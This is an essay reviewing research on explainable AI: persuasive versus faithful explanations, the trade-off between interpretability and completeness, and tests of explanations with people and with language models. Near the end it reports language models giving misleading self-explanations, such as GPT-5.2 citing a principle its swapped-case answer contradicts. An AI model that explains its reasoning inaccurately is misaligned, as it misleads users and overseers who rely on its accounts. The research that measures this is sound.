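The user sets λ, which works like Herman's C. In an invented case with one familiar and one unfamiliar feature, the model's output switches once the two changes add up to 1. With λ = 0, the optimal solution changes each feature by 0.5. With λ = 3, it changes the familiar feature by 0.8 and the unfamiliar one by 0.2. The sum of squared changes rises from 0.5 to 0.68, so the patient has to make a larger change by this measure, but most of it is in the feature she understands.

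The important difference from the user-conviction example is that Jeyasothy and colleagues consider only inputs to which the model actually gives the other answer. The user's knowledge therefore affects which true statement she receives but cannot make that statement false. Her understanding of the model may still be incomplete, since she might never learn that it uses blood sugar.

Jeyasothy and colleagues also point out that a method can use the same information instead to favour features that the user did not list. They suggest that an explanation in familiar terms can increase the user's confidence, while a complementary one can add to her knowledge. A system can therefore use information about its users' expectations without matching them, whereas Herman's user-conviction term can only reward explanations that match.

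### What later papers made of it

In their 2018 survey, Gilpin and colleagues present a narrower form of Herman's argument. They report Herman as warning that evaluations by people carry a "strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions" and can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, and they quote two ethical questions from Herman's paper. Two years later, Gerlings and colleagues, who reviewed 64 papers on explainable AI, stated as fact that humans have such a bias, citing Gilpin and colleagues rather than Herman. Herman had raised it only as a possibility and had presented no data.

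The summary also leaves out part of the warning. Herman was concerned about judges who reward an explanation for matching their own faulty idea of the model, which can happen even when the explanation becomes more complex. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age alone, but a doctor is sure it must use blood pressure. A tree that splits on age and then on blood pressure is longer and less accurate than one that splits only on age, yet the doctor may give it the higher score. If judges only had a preference for simplicity, researchers could correct for it by comparing explanations of equal length or by offering more detail. Neither step would help with this doctor, since the extra detail could match more of what she already believes.

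In the same passage, Gerlings and colleagues report that people lose trust in an explanation when its soundness is low. If so, people would score some inaccurate explanations lower, which would limit the drift Herman feared. But people can only react to unsoundness they notice, and the doctor in the example would see nothing wrong.

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) cites Herman for a trade-off between explaining a decision faithfully and making the explanation easy to understand. This is a fair reading, since Herman's abstract ends by discussing control over the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The 2019 paper also describes an apparent consensus in conceptual work that good explanations overlap with human intuitions. Herman hardly fits that consensus, because by Herman's argument such overlap can raise an explanation's score without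 making it more accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg probably made the most influential use of Herman's paper. They cite it for the contrast between faithfulness and plausibility, and treat "persuasiveness" as a synonym for plausibility. To show why confusing the two matters, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also go further than Herman by excluding all human judgement from tests of faithfulness.

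Jacovi and Goldberg's contrast differs somewhat from Herman's. Faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties, so an explanation can have one, both or neither. Herman's terms are mutually exclusive, because an explanation cannot have the greatest possible fidelity and also lose some of it. A descriptive explanation that happens to agree with the user's beliefs is highly plausible but not persuasive in Herman's sense. Herman's terms also rest on fidelity, so they cannot separate an explanation that follows the model's process from one that only matches its outputs, which is the difference Jacovi and Goldberg care about most. Their version is clearer, and it avoids the problem of the tree of depth 10, because an explanation's plausibility does not depend on how anyone defined the vehicle.

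Kunz and Kuhlmann apply Herman's terms to language models, which can be asked to justify their answers in writing. They note that researchers mostly treat highlighted input features as descriptive explanations and often regard free text as persuasive. They took 200 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with answers written by GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. At least two of three raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 included illustrations such as examples. One contained subjective criteria and none was misleading.

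Despite the last result, all 137 explanations could have been unfaithful, because the raters could not check whether an explanation described how GPT-4 had reached its answer. They counted an explanation as misleading if, for instance, it argued for a wrong answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves cite experiments by other researchers in which hidden cues in a prompt changed a model's answers but never appeared in its explanations.

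Kunz and Kuhlmann also describe two practices that resemble Herman's selection argument. In one, GPT-3, an earlier model, generates several candidate explanations and a filter keeps the most acceptable one. If "acceptable" means acceptable to people, the filter selects for appeal within a single system, with no conferences or imitation by other researchers involved. In the other, developers use Alpaca to train further models, and Kunz and Kuhlmann expect the style of its explanations to carry over to them. Herman was thinking in 2017 of researchers who copy each other's methods, but training models on each other's explanations could spread a bias in much the same way.

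### The withdrawal

Herman withdrew the paper on 30 October 2019, almost two years after posting it on arXiv. According to the accompanying note, Herman was "not happy with the writing and presentation of these ideas" and hoped to submit an updated and extended version in 2020. The note does not retract the argument or mention an error in it. An extended version could have settled what counts as a vehicle and what "functional" means.

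No such version seems to have appeared. Herman was also doing other research by August 2019, when the University of Washington's eScience Institute announced that Herman had won a $25,000 Mozilla grant to study how to measure bias in crowdsourced speech datasets.

Researchers kept citing the 2017 paper after its withdrawal, including Jacovi and Goldberg about half a year later and Kunz and Kuhlmann in 2024. The current arXiv entry has only the abstract, which mentions neither a preference for simple explanations nor a user's faulty beliefs about a model. Readers need the first version to check Gilpin and colleagues' summary against the original.

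## Gilpin and colleagues on interpretability against completeness

Gilpin and colleagues, six computer scientists at MIT, shared Herman's worry that human judges favour simple descriptions. They argued that to justify trust in an opaque model, an explanation must be both understandable to people and accurate enough to hold up under questions and audits. They also argued that these two goals conflict, and proposed a way to measure the conflict.

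### Two goals and a curve

Gilpin and colleagues define interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way people can understand. It depends on the user, because the description must be simple enough for her and use words she understands. They define completeness as describing the system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete if it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, which makes completeness close to fidelity.

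Gilpin and colleagues claim that interpretability and completeness are hard to achieve together. The most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, while the most interpretable ones often have little predictive power. They therefore argue that a method should be able to give simple descriptions as well as longer, more accurate ones, and that researchers should judge it along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness rather than at a single level of detail. They offer this as a safeguard against simple descriptions whose limits users cannot see.

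The invented lender has a short curve:

| Features used | A best explanation of that size | Cases matched, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model always approves | 5 |
| 1 | It approves if there is a guarantor | 7 |
| 2 | It approves if there is a guarantor or high income | 7 |
| 3 | It approves if there is a guarantor, or high income with low debt | 8 |

The second feature makes the explanation longer but no more accurate, since income only matters to this model in combination with debt.

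Suppose another method adds features in the order customers expect, first income, then debt, then the guarantor. Its best explanations match 5, 5, 5 and 8 cases. A researcher who compared only the full versions would call the two methods equal, but the curves show that one is much better for customers who will read only a line. When two curves cross, neither method is better at every level of detail, so the choice depends on how much detail the users can handle.

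The conflict is also much worse for some models than others. An explanation with only one condition matches this lender in seven cases of eight. But if another lender approved applicants who met an odd number of the three conditions, the curve would be 4, 4, 4 and 8, and no shortened explanation would do better than a coin toss. Researchers would therefore have to measure the conflict for each model.

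Counting features is only a rough measure of interpretability, even by Gilpin and colleagues' own definition. The income rule and the guarantor rule are equally long, but a customer who doesn't know what a guarantor is will understand only the income rule.

Gilpin and colleagues think surrogate models suit this kind of comparison because a program can compute both their size and their fidelity. A saliency map makes no predictions, so they suggest a narrower test for it. A researcher can cover each part of a picture in turn, record how much the model's output changes, and check whether the map marks the parts that change it most. An explanation that passes is accurate about one property of the model and can still be much easier to read than a full account.

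### Reasonable explanations of unreasonable models

People can also rate an explanation for reasonableness, meaning how well it matches their expectations. Gilpin and colleagues list this as one form of evaluation but warn against relying on it alone. Their warning mainly concerns systems that produce their own explanations, such as a network that answers questions about pictures and adds a "because" sentence. Developers train the part that writes these sentences on large collections of human-written explanations. One such system got good scores for user trust and explanation quality, although it wrote each explanation after the network had made its decision.

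The trouble is that a rating of the explanation is also a rating of the model. In an invented example, one lender's model refuses people with high debts and another's refuses people whose surnames begin with certain letters. Both refuse the same applicant, who has high debts and one of those surnames. She might read any of the following:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
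| **Sound model (uses debts)** | "Your debts are too high" (seems reasonable) | "Your surname begins with K" (seems unreasonable) |
| **Unsound model (uses surnames)** | "Your surname begins with K" (seems unreasonable) | "Your debts are too high" (seems reasonable) |

If the explanation cites her surname, she cannot tell whether the model is bad or the explanation is. If it cites her debts, both may be sound, or a bad explanation may be hiding a bad model. A hidden bad model is more dangerous because nothing prompts her to investigate. This is also likely to happen when developers train the explainer on human sentences, as with the Frogger network, since people rarely give surnames as a reason for refusing a loan.

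Researchers can tell these cases apart if they already know what the model does. Gilpin and colleagues describe a test of concept activation vectors, a method that looks for human concepts inside a network. Its developers trained several versions of a network on pictures with the class name printed as a caption, varying how often the caption was right. They used further tests to find out which networks relied on the caption. A faithful method should find a strong response to captions in those networks and a weak one in the others. But this only tests for flaws that researchers have thought to plant.

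### Being right and covering everything

Gilpin and colleagues' "completeness" combines two qualities that *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) had already separated. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is, or "nothing but the truth". Completeness, in this narrower sense, is how much of the system the explanation describes, or "the whole truth". Explaining a complex model as if it were a simpler one reduces soundness, while leaving out some of its reasoning reduces completeness. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, also treats soundness and completeness as two measures of fidelity.

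In the lender example, "A guarantor is enough for approval" is sound but incomplete, because it correctly predicts four of the eight cases and makes no prediction about the rest. "The model approves only people with a guarantor" predicts all eight but gets one wrong. The second statement makes more correct predictions, seven to four, but only the first can never mislead an applicant.

To see how the two qualities affect users, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 people on the website Last.fm. For each participant, it found the 15 most similar listeners, took artists from their lists, and chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, heard up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system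 had chosen it.

Everyone used the same recommender, and only the explanations varied. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, wrongly reports that simpler models gave worse recommendations in the study. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the 100 trees, the medium ones showed a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and the system's confidence in each song, and the most complete also included a flowchart of the whole process.

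Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements about the system and subtracting incorrect ones. The table summarises the four groups, each with four or five people.

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Benefits seemed low for the effort |
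| High | Low | Among the worst | More trust, but high perceived effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Best perceived return on effort, but the three lowest trust scores |

Kulesza and colleagues found that the group with the fullest explanations understood the system best, and that only its members correctly described how it chose songs. They had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. These results go against a simple trade-off between interpretability and completeness. Explanations that were sound but incomplete seemed to do harm. People who saw the 100-tree explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person against 3.3), and they looked at the flowchart less often than the low-soundness group.

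Oversimplification did reduce trust in this study. One participant who saw the one-feature explanations could not understand why the system kept returning to loudness and ignoring energy. But participants did not distinguish wrong explanations from incomplete ones. Those who saw unsound but complete explanations also doubted that the explanations were complete. The loss of trust shows that people can notice a crude simplification, especially when it recurs song after song, but not that they would notice a subtler one.

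The groups were so small that the results only suggest a pattern. The study also covers only the simple end of the curve, since even the fullest explanation showed just four of the 100 trees for each song. Other evidence is mixed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) cites work in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, but also a housing-price experiment in which people had more trouble predicting a model's output from longer explanations.

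In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) used the earlier findings to advise designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming users. They tested a program that sorted messages by whether they were about hockey or baseball. It started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and 77 people had half an hour to improve it. Forty of them saw which words the program used and could add words or change their importance. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages.

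People with explanations scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked. Their finished programs also sorted messages better, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77 (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect). These results are weak evidence about simplification, because the study compared explanations with no explanations, and the version with explanations also gave people more control. The program's design is more relevant to the trade-off, because Kulesza and colleagues chose a model simple enough to explain truthfully in a small space. They started it with ten words, after finding that using up to 50 did not improve its initial performance.

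### The reader's limits

Gilpin and colleagues note that the owner of a neural network can always give a perfectly complete explanation of it by revealing every operation and parameter. A person checking one operation per second would need more than 300 years to follow a single classification by ResNet, an image classifier. The explanation is complete, but it does not help anyone anticipate the network's behavior.

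This shows that their definition is ambiguous. The list is perfectly complete if a computer can make the predictions, but useless if a person must make them, in which case completeness depends partly on interpretability. The two versions of the definition can produce different curves. Suppose a reader of the lender's rules has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each condition, and any mistake reverses her answer. On average she will predict 5 cases correctly with no conditions, 6.4 with one, 5.9 with two and 5.8 with three. She does best with the guarantor rule, even though only the full rule is accurate.

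Choosing a readable kind of model does not remove the problem, because even a decision tree can grow too large to follow. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, suggest replacing long branches with summaries such as "large, light objects belong to class 1". These are easier to read, but they may no longer match the model.

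A system can instead let readers choose their own balance between interpretability and completeness. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 user study, compared short and detailed explanations that trace a model's output to its training data. Participants who could open the details step by step took in significantly more content but reported about as much mental effort as those who saw only a summary. People shown all the details at once did not consistently criticise the output better than people shown summaries. Users felt most comfortable with the summaries, so asking which version they liked would have missed the benefit of more detail. The result supports Gilpin and colleagues' request for several levels of description, as long as readers control the pace.

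### Models that serve as their own explanation

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid the tradeoff between interpretability and completeness by using inherently interpretable models, such as short lists of rules. She argues that every post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that captured everything the black box computes would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones has little reason to trust either the explanation or the model. An inherently interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model computes.

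Rudin is best known for claiming that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She is referring to how well a model predicts the world, whereas Gilpin and colleagues' claim is about how well an explanation describes a model. Even if Rudin is right that readable models predict as well as black boxes, the black boxes that people go on using would still be hard to explain.

Her evidence about predictive accuracy comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Researchers gained more by using interpretable models to find and correct problems in the data. She also reports that three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

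The 2015 message-sorting experiment shows that simplifying a program can make it perform worse. Among people who only labelled messages, the average F1 score was 0.77 when the program used ten words and 0.94 when it used every word in the labelled messages. Rudin might call this trade-off artificial, since she says that anyone can create one by removing parts of a model. But designers who need a short explanation sometimes remove parts, as Kulesza and colleagues did.

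Calling a model inherently interpretable also does not prove that its explanations are faithful. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat explanations built into a model as having full fidelity without a separate check. This is reasonable for their example, a set of decision rules that the model applies. But they also count attention as a built-in explanation. Attention weights are numbers that control how much each part of the input contributes at some step inside a network. An earlier step may already have mixed information from a neighboring "not" into the network's representation of "good", and a high weight on "good" would not show this.

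Jacovi and Goldberg reply that researchers must verify claims of inherent interpretability by the same standards they apply to post-hoc explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check counts only if it could refute the explanation. For example, a researcher could change the attention weights and reject the explanation if the output does not change as predicted.

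Language models are a hard case for Rudin's proposal because they are far too large to read. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report on Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The model passes its results through a layer of concepts before it chooses a word. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of three parts: concepts with human-readable labels, concepts that the model found without labels, and a remainder. Developers can strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

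The company reports that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The difference in computing power also affects this result, so it doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance. It would be better to compare the same kinds of network trained with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues found a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computing power, and no penalty that grew with scale. However, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in their smallest interpretable models and only 4% in Steerling. They acknowledge that this makes the small models look worse and exaggerates how quickly performance improves with scale, so the long-run effect of interpretability on performance remains uncertain.

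Madsen and colleagues also measured how much of the model's output the concepts account for. On average, 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score came through concepts, and the other 12.4% came from the remainder. The 87.6% includes unlabelled concepts, so a person can interpret less of the output than the figure suggests. The labels also need checking. Another language model rated how well each label fitted the words most closely tied to its concept, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

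The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words, and does not explain how the large network before it determines which concepts are present. There are more than 33,000 labelled concepts, so a reader will usually see only the few that contributed most. That short list is a simplified explanation, and its accuracy still depends on how much it leaves out.

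## The case for using people to test explanations

Gilpin and colleagues wanted researchers to judge an explanation method along a curve, from the simplest descriptions to the most accurate. A program can measure accuracy along that curve, but the length of an explanation is only a rough guide to whether people understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 that researchers have to test this with people. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, so anyone who calls a model interpretable is making a claim about what people can understand. Showing that an explanation uses only five features doesn't establish that people understand it.

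### Goals that nobody can write down

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the idea that people need explanations when they care about a goal they cannot fully specify. They think many other systems, such as postal-code sorters, need none, because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers understand the problem well enough to trust the system. The goal may be incomplete, as when a hospital's program is good at controlling cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking the medicine. Or it may be too abstract to code, as when a bank wants its loan model to be fair. An explanation can expose such a gap, because a person may recognise an unfair reason when she sees it even if she could not have listed every unfair reason in advance.

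On this view, no formula can fully replace a person in testing explanations. Someone who could write down everything she wanted from a model could test the model against that list and would not need an explanation. Formulas are also poor at comparing different kinds of explanation. Researchers often use sparsity, meaning a small number of parts, as a proxy for interpretability. But one model may rely on five features and another on five typical patients, and counting parts does not show which is easier to understand.

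Doshi-Velez and Kim see some merit in the "you'll know it when you see it" standard behind much existing practice, because the people who find a model understandable are the right judges. But they object that such impressions cannot show which of two interpretable models is more interpretable, or whether a model that suits one task will suit another.

### The table of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to replace impressions with data from a large table of tasks and methods. Researchers could then use the hidden factors behind the results to predict which methods would suit an untried task. Each cell of the table requires a study in a real application, so Doshi-Velez and Kim propose shared collections of tasks, ideally with experts who have agreed to do the assessing.

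They also suggest factors that researchers could test in cheaper experiments. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. Methods may differ in how many "cognitive chunks", or basic units of explanation, they use, and in whether the chunks are raw measurements or concepts such as "neurological disorder".

Herman objected that each cell mixes the properties of an explanation with the traits of its users, so a hidden factor could represent either. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention such a trait themselves when they suggest that experts may prefer a larger model "which confirms facts they know" to a smaller, more opaque one. Suppose two methods each help doctors diagnose 80% of patients correctly. The first does so whatever the doctor expected. With the second, doctors are correct for 95% of patients when the model's reasons match their expectations and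 65% when they do not, and the two situations are equally common. Both cells would contain 80%, although the second method works badly whenever the model disagrees with the doctor.

Herman's objection is correct, but researchers could meet it by recording what each user expected and splitting the cells by expectation. It also has less force against this table than against ratings, because the cells record performance. If doctors liked an explanation that led them to wrong diagnoses, its method would still score badly. The objection is a good reason not to read the hidden factors as facts about explanations alone, but a weaker reason not to use the table to choose a method for a particular hospital.

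### People who caught a bad model

The paper that introduced LIME contains some of the best early evidence for testing explanations on people. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants could be right or wrong about a model.

In the first experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose between two classifiers that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was trained on raw newsgroup posts, including the accidental clues in their headers, and the other on a version with many of these clues removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%).

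The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw six documents, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two explanation methods, LIME and a simpler one, and two ways of choosing documents, at random or to cover many important words. They used 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, and best with LIME and documents chosen to cover many important words. Someone who looked only at accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the wrong classifier.

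The second experiment tested whether such workers could repair the worse classifier. Ten people read its explanations and marked words it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it separately for each person, showed each of the ten new versions to five more people, and repeated the process to produce 250 final versions. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and, when the documents were well chosen, removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although no worker had seen those pages.

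In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

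These explanations lowered trust in a model that did not deserve it, whereas trust should have risen if people simply found explanations reassuring. But the husky experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have become more suspicious because they were looking at the same photographs a second time.

The flaws were also easy to recognise once the explanations exposed them, since few people think "Posting" is evidence of atheism. In the first experiment, workers could succeed by choosing the classifier with the more plausible explanations. This worked because LIME's explanations were reasonably faithful, which Ribeiro and colleagues had checked separately on models whose features they knew. If an explanation method had shown "God" in place of "Posting", the same common sense could have led workers to choose the wrong classifier. The experiments are good evidence that people can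 judge a model from faithful explanations, but the participants never had to judge whether an explanation was faithful.

### What slows readers down

Tests with people can also check the formulas that researchers use in place of them. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, measured which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They cite Herman for the point that explanations can persuade rather than inform, and exclude persuasion from their study.

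Participants checked recommendations for imaginary aliens, so that their own knowledge of food or medicine would not affect their answers. Each person saw a list of rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation of foods or drugs, then decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, without any machine-learning model. They recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and analysed answers from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

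| Change to the rules | Extra time, foods | Extra time, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| One more new concept | 8.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| One more item in what a rule recommends | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

An explanation might define a new concept on its own line, such as "windy" meaning that the alien is coughing or checking the news. People took about 15 seconds longer for foods and 12 seconds longer for drugs with these separate definitions than with rules that wrote out the meaning each time. Narayanan and colleagues had expected the definitions to make people faster. A researcher who designed a measure of simplicity by intuition could easily have rewarded the slower version.

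Accuracy hardly changed, so people mostly handled complexity by taking more time. They nevertheless rated longer explanations lower, by about 0.17 points per line for foods and 0.19 for drugs on a ten-point scale. Going from two lines to ten would therefore lower an explanation's rating by about one and a half points, even if people could use it almost as well. This supports Herman's suspicion of ratings and shows that preference and performance can differ within one experiment. However, the practice questions had excluded many people who made mistakes, so complexity may harm accuracy more than the study found. The study also barely tests Herman's main worry, that explanations can please people by confirming their beliefs, because participants had no beliefs about the aliens.

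### Good decisions from meaningless highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measuring people's performance, instead of collecting their ratings, still does not test whether an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People could perform well by using the highlights to tell when the model is right, even though the highlights don't show how it reached its answer.

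Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 quiz questions correctly. A user without explanations accepts every answer and gets 80 right. A user with the highlights soon learns to accept the model's answer when content words are highlighted and to work out her own when punctuation is highlighted. If she can answer 12 of the 20 questions the model gets wrong, her total is 92, even though the highlighted words are random.

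The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users in the same way. They therefore exclude users' performance from tests of faithfulness, along with human judgement of an explanation's quality. They also rule out comparisons with right answers supplied by people, because an explanation method should work equally well when the model is wrong.

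The invented system, which highlights words at random, would fail a test without human evaluators. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one such test, called erasure, in which a researcher deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. Deleting the randomly highlighted words should have no more effect than deleting any others.

This objection applies less to the husky experiment than to a test that measures only decisions. Students also had to say what the classifier was using, and Ribeiro and colleagues knew the answer because they had planted the flaw. Random highlights might have shown students when to distrust the classifier, but would not have led 25 of them to mention snow.

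### Predicting the model without its explanation

Forward simulation, in which participants predict a model's output, also tests their knowledge of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept it as a way to measure fidelity, and it does not break their rule against judging quality because participants never have to say whether an explanation is good. But researchers have to subtract what people could guess without the explanation. If a model classifies film reviews correctly 80% of the time, a careful reader can predict its output 80% of the time by assuming that it agrees with her.

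Subtracting a reader's unaided score is not enough to rule out Jacovi and Goldberg's system, in which the highlights are a code for the model's output. Given a clearly positive review, a reader can predict "positive" if content words are highlighted and "negative" if punctuation is. She will be right every time, 20 percentage points better than without the highlights, but she will not learn which words influence the model.

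Colin, Fel and colleagues prevented this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) by hiding the explanations during the test. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures without explanations. A code would be useless then, so the explanations could help only if people had learned something from them that applied to new pictures.

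The study had 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk, about 240 of whom passed the checks in each of three tasks. Each person received one kind of explanation or none. Colin and colleagues gave some participants fake explanations, heat maps calculated from the picture without using the model. If any heat map helped just by making people pay closer attention, the fake ones should have helped too. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to people without explanations, who score 1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

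| Task | Fake map | Plain gradient map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.20* | 1.34* |
| Leaves of two plant families | 1.02 | 1.13* | 1.13* | 1.10 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad is a less noisy version of the gradient map. In the husky task, people correctly predicted the model's output 62% of the time on average without explanations and 82% with Grad-CAM. This study provides stronger evidence than the 2016 experiment because it had comparison groups and measured understanding directly instead of asking about trust.

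Colin and colleagues tested six methods, and none helped with the foxes. They suspect that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there, the same objection Rudin raised. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if both foxes have ears and the reader does not know which ear shape the network associates with which fox.

They also compared these results with a standard computed test of faithfulness, in which a program removes the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how far the model's score for the class falls. Some of the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful to people, and the overall relationship between test scores and usefulness was weak or perhaps negative. A researcher who used only the computed test might therefore choose a method that doesn't help people.

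This finding is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to separate faithfulness from usefulness, which makes more sense if the two can diverge. The computed test may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues note that its result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed pixels, and that the test favours methods that use the same replacement internally. The finding is a good reason to keep people in tests of usefulness, but it doesn't show that they are especially able to detect unfaithful explanations.

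Simulation tests are also limited as measures of usefulness. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), by Liao, Zhang and colleagues including Doshi-Velez, cites an earlier finding by Buçinca and others that these tests are poor predictors of success in real tasks. For example, a doctor advised by a model mainly needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and she could learn to predict its advice without getting better at spotting its errors. Liao and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose tests that suit the intended use. They also criticize studies that ask people which explanation is "better" without saying for what purpose.

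### Language models that explain themselves

Since 2025, several groups have applied simulation tests to language models' explanations of their own answers. They mostly use a version of counterfactual simulation that differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as a test in which the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. An explanation that only encodes the first output does little to help the participant predict the second.

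The altered inputs must be chosen carefully, however. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Without knowing that, she could fail even if the explanation were perfectly faithful. This may be why Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, suggest that the test suits tasks requiring a skill better than tasks requiring knowledge. They found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

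Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, made the predictions, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

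gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. For the models in the study, it ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations that a different model had written for the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. If a model's explanation were only a plausible story about its answer, a stronger model should have been able to write one at least as useful. This is some evidence that models have information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack.

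Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

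A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help five language models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones' predictions worse, because the explanations made confident and specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because it used different tasks. A score from one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another.

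Results with language models as predictors also may not apply to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both. The study collected answers and explanations from three older language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, for yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Averaged across the three, explanations improved a weaker language model's accuracy in predicting the answers to altered questions by about 30 percentage points, and a stronger one's by about 15. The 28 human volunteers saw answers only from GPT-4, and their accuracy rose by two points, from 61.4% to 63.4%. A language model's predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

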